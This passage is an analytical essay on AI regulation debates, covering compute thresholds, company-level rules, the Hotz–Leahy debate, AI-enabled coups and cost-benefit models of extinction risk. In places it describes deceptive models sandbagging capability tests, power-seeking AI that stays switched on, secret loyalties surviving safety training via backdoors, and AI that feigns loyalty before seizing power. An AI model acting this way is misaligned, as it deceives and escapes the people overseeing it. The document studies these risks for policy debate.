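Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No government had explained why it chose $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ rather than some other number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur in models far below either threshold.

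Hooker also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the six-FLOP rule Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute. It still did better with less, as Hooker says, but better methods had to make up for a much smaller difference than the parameter counts suggest.

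Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, which may make it more dangerous, but none of these links is perfect. They defend compute only as a first filter. A developer can't easily use less of it without making the model worse. Tests of a model's abilities track the danger more closely, but a developer can run them only once the model exists, and a company or a deceptive model could deliberately do badly on them. Heim and Koessler would leave harms like bias and privacy violations to rules that apply at any size.

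So the disagreement is largely about what happens to a model above the threshold. If its developer only has to notify the government and run some tests, including a harmless model by mistake does little damage, and the threshold can be crude. If the developer needs permission before release, the same mistake could keep the model off the market for months. Hooker's criticisms therefore count much more against a licensing regime that relies on compute alone than against a disclosure law. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend attaching lighter and less final duties to cruder measures.

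Events since 2024 have tended to support Hooker. Heim and Koessler expected any shift away from the main training run to be gradual, but o1 appeared within months. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes what regulators stand to lose from this shift. When developers improved models mainly by enlarging the main training run, officials could track chips and electricity to see who was building what and roughly predict how capable the result would be.

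Few recent assessments recommend abandoning thresholds altogether, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor requested when he vetoed SB 1047, calls them imperfect but often necessary and says lawmakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in the main training run as a good example of a proxy that went wrong. It defines the frontier with a twelve-month cut-off instead, but acknowledges that time-based rules also have problems and that simple proxies are easier for companies to predict.

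Hooker's remedy is a threshold that moves automatically so that it always catches a certain percentile of the models released that year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. Kumar and Manning tested a similar rule, which covers every model whose training run is at least a tenth the size of the largest so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. This design is the best way to keep the promise to small developers.

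But a relative threshold depends on the size of the largest training run, not on how dangerous a model is. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, which used $10^{27}$ FLOP, so that a company training with $2 \times 10^{26}$ is covered. If a rival then completes a run of $5 \times 10^{27}$, the threshold rises to $5 \times 10^{26}$ and the company is no longer covered, although its model is as dangerous as before. The company also couldn't have known, when it planned the run, whether the rule would apply.

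Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that regulators should watch what AI systems do in the real world rather than what they are able to do, since no test can anticipate every tool and setting. He would keep some testing as a baseline. His comparison with prison fits a ban better than a duty to publish a safety plan. Oversight that starts at deployment would also have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were still in an internal test.

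### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the few companies at the frontier instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous. The law would cover a company if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or on computing passed a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too quickly for rules about each product to keep up.

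Their proposal avoids most of the counting problems. It covers any company above the spending line, whether the company's next advance comes from a bigger training run, longer reasoning or a small distilled model. The law can also address risks that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. The proposal would also cover a company with large investments but no sales, which SB 53's revenue test doesn't guarantee.

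Ball, though a prominent skeptic, accepts that a law can be narrow enough to spare small developers, and he supported SB 53, which partly follows this approach. But he and his co-author leave open what covered companies should have to do. Either a disclosure law or a licensing regime could use the same trigger, so agreeing on it settles only part of the argument between skeptics and safety advocates.

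A spending test could wrongly cover a company that spends billions on harmless AI, unless the law defines the relevant research carefully. A company might also split itself up to stay below the threshold, so the law would have to add up the spending of related companies, as SB 53 does for revenue. And if better training methods reduce the cost of training a dangerous model to \$3.5 million in two years, a small company could build one while spending far less than the threshold. Legislators could add a test of what such a company's models can do, but then someone would have to test small companies' models, a burden that thresholds were supposed to spare them.

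## Reply two: accepting some concentration of power

A rule that applies only to the largest developers still leaves the most powerful models with those developers, and a strict licensing regime might leave those models with a single developer. Some safety advocates reply that this concentration of power is worth accepting for the sake of safety.

Suppose each developer of a very powerful system has a 1% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others, and that one loss of control is enough to cause extinction. With $N$ developers, the chance of extinction is

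$$1 - 0.99^{N},$$

which is 3% for three developers, 26% for 30 and 95% for 300. Supervision also gets thinner. A regulator with 60 inspectors can put 20 in each of three companies, but has only one for every five companies if there are 300. Advocates add that a government can break up a monopoly later, as American courts did with Standard Oil in 1911, whereas nobody can undo extinction.

A few advocates have openly accepted the trade-off. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". The same year Ian Hogarth, an investor who soon afterwards led the British government's AI taskforce, suggested in the *Financial Times* confining the work to one highly secure facility, and wrote that "all other attempts to build God-like AI would become illegal". Leahy, whose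 company employed Miotti at the time, acknowledged in a debate with Hotz that August that he would "take a hit as a free man" if he joined a pact against building a doomsday device.

### The Hotz and Leahy debate

Hotz thought the amount of intelligence in the world would keep rising whatever governments did, so they could affect only who had it. He compared the owner of a superintelligence to a chicken farmer, who rules his chickens because he is more intelligent, not because he is bigger, since he rules cows too. Hotz said "I do not want to be a chicken" because he thought that if only trusted people could get enough computing power, they would rule everyone else the same way.

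He wanted a powerful AI on his own computer to protect him from manipulation and spam, because he didn't think Google or OpenAI was on his side. He also expected large numbers of AIs to restrain each other, as people do. He said a single AI a hundred times smarter than a person could take over all of Microsoft's cloud computers, but not if Microsoft had an equally powerful AI checking its security.

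Hotz rejects the assumption that one loss of control is enough to cause a catastrophe. With 300 developers and a 1% failure rate, about three systems would go rogue, and he would expect the other 297 to contain them. That works only if the failures are independent and no rogue system is far ahead of the rest. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, most of the 297 may fail as well.

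Leahy expected something close to that. He agreed with Hotz that a superintelligence obeying a sadist could be worse than one that killed everyone by accident. But he didn't think anyone would have an obedient one, because nobody knew how to build it. By default, he said, superintelligent systems would fight or cooperate with each other and ignore people. Giving people systems that nobody can control would therefore not protect them.

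He used chess to explain why such systems would seek power. A chess program playing to win will try to get queens only because a queen can do more than a pawn. In the same way, an AI with almost any goal does better if it has more resources and stays switched on.

Leahy then asked whether Hotz, with plenty of time and money, could build a model as good as Meta's LLaMA 65B that nobody could ever trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he couldn't. He claimed only that he could build an AI that was on his side, which he distinguished from one that nobody could exploit. The distinction is reasonable, but an AI gives its owner poor protection if a stronger AI can turn it against them, and Hotz himself believed that a weaker intelligence could never stand up to a stronger one.

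By the end, he had accepted that some kinds of AI would inevitably seek power, and that he couldn't stop his own if it turned on him. He planned to treat it as an equal and hope for the best. Leahy admired his consistency, but few people who want protection from AI would find this plan reassuring.

By Leahy's argument, a supervised laboratory that can't control its system protects no one either. Restricting AI to a few developers reduces the number of attempts to build such systems and may give researchers more time, but it doesn't itself solve the control problem.

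The two also disagreed about who would misuse AI. Leahy asked whether federal agents who seized a powerful system were more likely to kill everyone than the small number of people online who say they want AI to replace humanity. Hotz thought the agents were more likely to kill everyone, but the online extremists were more likely to kill most people. He accepted that open release would give the extremists the technology, and compared this to Signal, an encrypted messaging app that terrorists use along with everyone else. But an AI that could design a pathogen would help an attacker much more directly than Signal, which mainly helps people keep secrets.

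Leahy had acted on his view. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he founded and led EleutherAI, an open-source community, before moving to closed work at Conjecture.

Leahy and Hotz came closest to agreeing on limits to computing power. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on training compute. Hotz said he might accept a cap far above what GPT-4 used, but would rather limit each organization to a share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20%. A share limit guards against one organization dominating the others, but not against dangerous systems, because everyone's allowance doubles if the world's computing power does. To enforce it, governments would have to know who owns most of the world's chips, which would require some of the same registers as MIRI's draft treaty.

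### How a small lead could grow

Hotz wanted any AI breakthrough published at once, before the government could seize it. He doubted that anyone would find a method a million times better than existing ones, and thought a tenfold advantage wouldn't upset the balance of power. Leahy replied that the discoverer could run the system on a thousand machines and have those copies improve it.

The answer depends on how AI progress feeds on itself, as Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours. If every project grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. For a simple example, let a project's capability $x$ grow in proportion to its own square, because better AI does more of the research:

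$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - kx_0t}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the capability at the start and $k$ sets the speed. Let the leader start at 1.1 and the follower at 1.

| $kt$ | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times |

The lead hardly changes for half of this period and then grows extremely fast, so a regulator watching it would get little warning. A real project would run out of chips and electricity long before it followed the formula to its end. In Buterin's worst case, which is more abrupt, one project makes a sudden leap, uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and takes over.

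Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI was already producing much of Anthropic's code and that models might be a year or two from building their successors on their own. He has an interest in making his company's progress sound impressive, and faster coding doesn't guarantee growth of this kind. But if he is right, competition may not preserve the balance that Hotz relies on. A government that had deliberately left one developer in front would be in an even worse position.

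### Can anyone break up an AI monopoly later?

Breaking up a company takes years, while leads in AI have lasted months. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. The government also had to be stronger than AT&T, and it relied on judges, officials and the company's own staff to carry out the order.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to produce things, and if enough of them refuse, he falls. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed in three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal to him alone could ignore strikes, and could even replace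 the allies who had helped him take power.

Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one company could run a replacement workforce of one to ten billion copies, each working five times as many hours as a person. Together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could exploit this:

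- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state insists that military robots obey his orders. Their designers train them to obey both him and the law but don't settle which comes first, so in some situations they follow an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive has a company's AI engineers build hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Those systems pass it on to their successors, until an army buys some of them.
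- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into an army's robots or find weaknesses in a constitution.

Researchers have already shown that a hidden instruction can survive safety training, which is one ingredient of secret loyalty. In 2024 a team at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But nobody has shown that a hidden instruction could pass undetected through several generations of systems and then a military inspection.

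The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. It would have to outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and control robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges wide disagreement about whether and when such AI will exist. A coup could succeed before everything is automated, since some past plotters needed only a few battalions and a way to keep the rest of the army from intervening.

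So advocates are right that a monopoly is easier to reverse than extinction, but only while its opponents can still withhold their labour or use force. After that, the monopolist could stay in power indefinitely. A coup might also lead to the loss of control that the monopoly was supposed to prevent. An AI that only pretended to be loyal could help the plotters take over the country and then seize power from them. In the earlier notation, concentrating power can raise both $q$ and the chance that AI escapes control.

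*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI against the state, a private group could build its own armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Having few developers helps most against the private army, because inspectors have fewer places to look. It helps least against the elected leader, who may appoint the inspectors and has only a few companies to intimidate. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 directive within hours, which suggests that a leader could quickly get his way if only one or two companies mattered.

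### Designs that limit concentrated power

Many people want safety rules but not a monopoly. Amodei, for example, lists a dictator or rogue company seizing power among his five main risks from AI, separately from loss of control. He asks for limited rules for now, and stronger ones only if better evidence of danger appears.

#### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin's d/acc (the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential) tries to avoid the trade-off by changing which technologies arrive first. If people had good protection against pathogens, hacking and propaganda, they could safely let powerful AI spread. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) is a talk from a summit on these subjects, decentralized AI and brain technology. The plan's weakness is timing, since a country can't install better ventilation in every school as fast as a company can release a model.

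Buterin debated Verdon on a show that a16z crypto released on 25 March 2026. They discussed whether anyone can steer technological progress, whether to slow AI down, and whether open-source software, open hardware and AI on people's own machines can keep power dispersed. Verdon shares Buterin's dislike of monopoly but wants to go as fast as possible.

According to an article published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the best argument against d/acc is that training a frontier model takes specialized chips from a handful of companies, which decentralized software does little to change, and that slowing down to build defences could let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. The point about chips is strong, but it counts against Verdon's approach too. AI companies have competed fiercely for years and still depend on the same few suppliers.

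As a stronger fallback, Buterin suggested in January 2025 preparing a worldwide "soft pause", which could cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The permission would be the same for every chip, so the bodies could stop all the chips or none. The council in MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, could switch off particular chips, which gives it leverage over particular countries. Buterin's design removes most of that leverage, though any one of the three bodies could still threaten to stop AI worldwide.

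#### Several licensed developers

A government could license several competitors instead of one. In the example at the start of this section, going from one developer to five raises the chance of extinction from 1% to about 5%. Assuming extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, licensing five is worth doing if it lowers the chance of tyranny by more than four percentage points.

This works only if the competitors can check each other. Forethought recommends that developers share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that nobody be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. It advises against a single national project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. But five companies in one country are a weak safeguard against that country's government, which can license, threaten or take over all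 of them.

#### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. These evaluators could watch the people in charge as well as look for dangerous models, which are the focus of most discussion of the idea. They could check how a company uses its computing power, search training data and code for signs of secret loyalty, and find out whether any executive has a private copy of a model without its usual restrictions. Forethought wants security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from getting such a copy.

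Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily are useful mainly while the company still wants them there. A chief executive who planned to seize power would probably find a reason to send them away, though their departure would be a warning if they were free to disclose it publicly. A law guaranteeing their access would prevent the executive from sending them away, but it would not prevent the government that enforces the law from doing so.

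#### Legal limits on government

Legislators can restrict what officials do with AI as well as what companies build. For example, they could ban government AI systems from serving a political party's interests and require military AI systems to refuse illegal orders.

Such laws would have changed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Congress had clearly outlawed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon's own wording would have excluded it. Voters could also change such a law later, which they can't do with a company's contract. The limit would still depend on courts enforcing it and officials obeying the courts.

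#### Open global investment

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the fear of uncontrolled AI, described another approach, which he called "open global investment". One or more companies would develop advanced AI under rules set by their home country's government, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares. Bostrom compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory like CERN. The model's main attraction is that it uses existing company and property law, so governments could adopt it quickly. Foreigners with a stake in the leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it or race against it.

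Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 is a step in this direction, since many more people can now own part of the company. But owning shares doesn't always bring control, so Bostrom's model spreads the profits of AI more reliably than power over it. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a minority of Meta's shares but most of the votes, because some shares carry more votes than others. People too poor to invest would get nothing directly, and the host government could still seize the company or cancel foreigners' rights.

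### What would settle the disagreement

Hotz's case is strongest where defenders can keep up with attackers. This is more likely with software than with pathogens, though GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that even software fixes can come too late. So it would make sense to restrict models that can help design pathogens more tightly than models that can only hack, rather than choosing between openness and concentration for all of AI.

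Regulators could plausibly supervise the few companies now at the frontier. If hundreds of companies can build equally dangerous systems a few years later, regulators will have to supervise many more developers or stop many more from building. Concentration would then only have delayed the danger, and its value would depend on whether researchers had used the delay to learn how to control the systems or build defences against them.

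Finally, somebody has to be able to remove the supervisors. An agency head whom a legislature can dismiss and courts can overrule is much less dangerous than a council that only its own members can change, though the Anthropic cases showed that courts restrain officials unevenly. Forethought wants protections in place before AI systems can meaningfully assist with a coup, because until then a would-be ruler needs help from people who can refuse.

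## Reply three: the costs are small next to extinction

Safety advocates often grant that a rule would cost money, delay useful products and perhaps help the largest firms. Their third reply is that none of this matters much if the rule makes it less likely that everyone dies. Permanent tyranny is too large to dismiss in this way, so it needs its own term in the comparison. A rule is worth having if

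$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L_E > C + q \times L_T.$$

As before, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the risks without the rule and with it, here counting extinction alone, and $q$ is the added chance of permanent tyranny. The new terms are:

- $L_E$, the loss from extinction, in dollars, lives or any other unit that also fits the other losses;
- $C$, the ordinary cost of the rule, including compliance, weaker competition and benefits that arrive late;
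- $L_T$, the loss from permanent tyranny.

### How p(doom) changes the verdict

Ignoring ordinary costs, suppose that permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction is 5%, a rule that removes a tenth of that risk lowers it by half a percentage point, and a one-point rise in the risk of tyranny would cancel the benefit. If the risk of extinction is 50%, the same rule lowers it by five points, and the risk of tyranny would have to rise by ten points to cancel the benefit.

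| Extinction risk without the rule | Cut, if the rule removes a tenth | Added tyranny risk that cancels the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball's figure) | 0.001 points | 0.002 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 90% (Tegmark's figure) | 9 points | 18 points |

Now suppose two legislators agree that a licensing law would remove a tenth of the extinction risk and add three points of tyranny risk, which they count as equal to 1.5 points of extinction risk. The legislator with a p(doom) of 5% sees a net loss of one point, and the one with a p(doom) of 50% sees a net gain of 3.5. They will vote differently even though they agree about the law's effects. More research on licensing won't settle their disagreement, because it is about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

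The result also depends on how bad tyranny is relative to extinction. Hotz would rather die than live under tyranny, so for him $L_T$ is larger than $L_E$. If tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, raising its probability by a quarter of a percentage point is enough to cancel the gain in the 5% case.

People with a high p(doom) often think that mild rules remove much less than a tenth of the risk. Someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone won't think a published safety plan helps much. This pushes them towards the strictest rules, which also have the largest $q$.

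### What a small cut in the risk is worth

American agencies value a life at about \$10 million when they write safety rules. A one-in-a-million cut in everyone's chance of dying is therefore worth \$10 per person, or about \$3.4 billion for the whole United States. Suppose a disclosure law makes five companies spend \$25 million a year each on testing, the amount Scott Alexander assumed. The law's benefit would cover the \$125 million cost of a year of testing if the law lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 27 million.

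That is why advocates are unimpressed by complaints about compliance costs. But nobody can measure a one-in-27-million reduction in the risk, or tell it apart from a slight increase.

The calculation counts only Americans alive today. Some advocates add everyone who might live in the future, which makes $L_E$ astronomically large. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't use it to guide policy and don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

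*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected. If a life is valued at \$10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

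In his model, people decide what share of their income to spend on AI safety each year for ten years, and at the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't. His baseline assumptions are:

- the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The 1% is cautious, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount rises to 29.5% of GDP.

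Since the true values are unknown, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth, so it would be best to spend nothing.

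Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed the paper at a conference, called it "admirably bold" given the huge uncertainty about its parameters. The results support the advocates' claim about size, but they are about spending, and a government can fund safety research without acquiring any power over who may build AI. A large research budget has a $q$ close to zero, but an advocate can't assume the same of a licensing regime.

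### Whether regulation lowers the risk at all

Large stakes can't show that a rule works. If $p_1$ is higher than $p_0$, the left side of the inequality is negative, and a larger $L_E$ makes the rule look worse.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments would probably raise the risk of extinction. Officials have little reason to care about extinction, he says, because most of the loss would fall outside their own country and after the next election. He points to public debt and climate change, where governments also leave large burdens to later generations and foreigners.

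Officials do have a strong reason to compete with other armed forces. Tabarrok therefore expects governments to restrict private AI while they race to build military AI. He says the same happened with nuclear technology, when states built the most dangerous weapons in history while cracking down on civilian use.

Tabarrok also thinks other interests will redirect whatever the safety movement achieves. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to review the environmental effects of their decisions, and he says it now exempts oil and gas projects but not solar and wind farms. He saw early signs of this in May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman of his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs."

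When a reader asked why companies would do better when they care about the next quarter's profits, Tabarrok answered that a company's value today depends on its future earnings. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust his soil, because he wants to sell the farm. That is a fair point about many long-term harms, but not about extinction. A company worth \$1 trillion can lose at most \$1 trillion if everyone dies, while at the official value of a life the loss to Americans alone would be about \$3,400 trillion.

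Kokotajlo replied on the forum LessWrong that the people who want such rules already know how governments fail. He said he had often raised regulatory capture himself and even called it the most likely outcome. He summed up their position as "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because worlds that don't regulate artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most mental work) "are even more doomed". He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

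The comparison to surgery works if the surgery helps more often than it kills, which Tabarrok disputes. Kokotajlo's answer depends on the rule, and he doesn't want more regulation in general. At a minimum, he would make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals they are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe the systems have those goals. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run.

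Tabarrok's argument applies much better to the UN project than to the reporting rule. He says many safety proposals would require permits for AI models, much as the environmental law does for construction, and permits are a better target for regulatory capture than a duty to publish.

#### Misalignment against totalitarianism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Kokotajlo, described the disagreement between the two legislators as a real split among people who fear AI. He wrote that people with a p(doom) of 10% used to be natural allies of those above 80%, but that the rules the second group considers strong enough might themselves cause an existential catastrophe. They could lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of making AI safe when companies would have done it better. Ngo wasn't sure how likely this was, but he thought it likely enough to end the alliance.

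Another commenter, Rudi C, wrote that extinction is preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state, and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, answered that he arguably had, and that his parents definitely had. He thinks AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supports a pause partly to give people time to deal with that danger. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he supports some kinds of regulation because he expects them to reduce the risk of totalitarianism.

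If Dai and Kokotajlo are right about a particular rule, its $q$ is negative and the tyranny term becomes a reason to adopt it. This seems plausible for public reporting, which would make it harder for a company or a government to build a very powerful system in secret. It is less plausible for a rule that stops private developers while officials continue, which is what Rudi C expected. Kokotajlo shared some of this worry, fearing the tests then under discussion would end in a pause that spared the big companies. He said this was part of why he had left OpenAI.

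The commenter Seth Herd reported that many LessWrong readers think the situation is so desperate that "merely rolling the dice to change anything would make sense", though he isn't one of them. This view has some basis, since a bad rule can add at most ten percentage points to a risk that is already 90%, while a good one could remove far more. Ngo answered with a remark by another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, that people who believe everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up, because their best hope is that they are wrong. In that case, a reckless rule could ruin a future that would have gone well.

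### The lives that delay might cost

If AI speeds up the discovery of medicines, as Andreessen expects, a rule that delays AI causes deaths as well as financial losses, so $C$ may not be small.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day. That is 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett said a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worth the lives lost. He thought a pause might do this but doubted most explanations of how. Kokotajlo thought that a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause.

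This standard is hard to meet even for a light rule. Using Alexander's cost figures, disclosure laws might set the leading developer back by up to six days. If AI would have ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, a six-day delay would mean a million more deaths, and the law would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.0125 percentage points (one in 8,000) to make up for them. At a p(doom) of 5%, that is only 1/400 of the risk, but at Ball's 0.01%, even a law that removed the whole risk would fall short.

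No AI will end all deaths on the day it arrives. Bostrom notes that new treatments usually go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world. A realistic estimate of the deaths caused by six days of delay is therefore much lower than a million, but those deaths could still outweigh the law's compliance costs.

#### Jones on growth and risk

Jones (2023) used an earlier model, in *The A.I. Dilemma*, to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. A journal published a later version in 2024. In the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

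A year of life in the United States is worth about \$250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. So a year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and it gains 10%. People should go ahead. But as they get richer, they have more to lose, and the value of a year of life rises. They should stop once it reaches

$$\frac{\text{yearly growth}}{\text{yearly risk}} = \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10$$

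times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off, which economists describe with a parameter, $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, satisfaction approaches an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss from a year of AI is 12% and the gain is 10%, so they should not start in either case.

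Jones's second model has a single gamble at the beginning. If AI doesn't kill everyone, growth rises from 2% a year to 10%, and the death rate may fall by half. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| $\gamma$ | Faster growth only | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

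When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, the more usual values, even infinite wealth can't justify much risk on its own. Longer lives can justify a lot, because they directly offset the risk of death. So a skeptic who wants to defend a 10% risk has to argue from medical advances rather than economic growth.

Giving more weight to future generations doesn't reliably favour caution either. If AI brings only wealth, this weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

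Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to include a pause. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause turned out to be best under some of his assumptions.

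#### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's paper is about waiting. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

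$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true up to about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would take a 97% risk of death for a small chance of living 1,400 years, and hardly anyone proposes to ban superintelligence permanently. The more useful part of the paper is about how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk every year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
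|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| A tenth | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during that year. This counts against waiting only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so it adds two points back. The best delay in this case is therefore only a few months.

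The 2.5% annual chance of death exaggerates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years of life but puts far too many deaths in the near future. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the true chance is under 0.8% a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%, and the best delay in the example grows from eight months to several years.

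The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If people value distant years less, at a discount rate of 3%, a 50% risk that never falls becomes a reason not to launch at all. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the best delays get shorter. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours launching sooner.

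Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Kokotajlo's pause, around the arrival of AGI, would come at much the same stage.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The go-or-never calculation invites that reading. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, the best choice in the paper's model is to wait more than nine years, which few accelerationists would accept. Bostrom also warns that his results aren't policy advice. His calculations leave out future generations and the side effects of enforcing a pause, though he lists a more totalitarian future and a pause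 that never ends among the risks of pausing.

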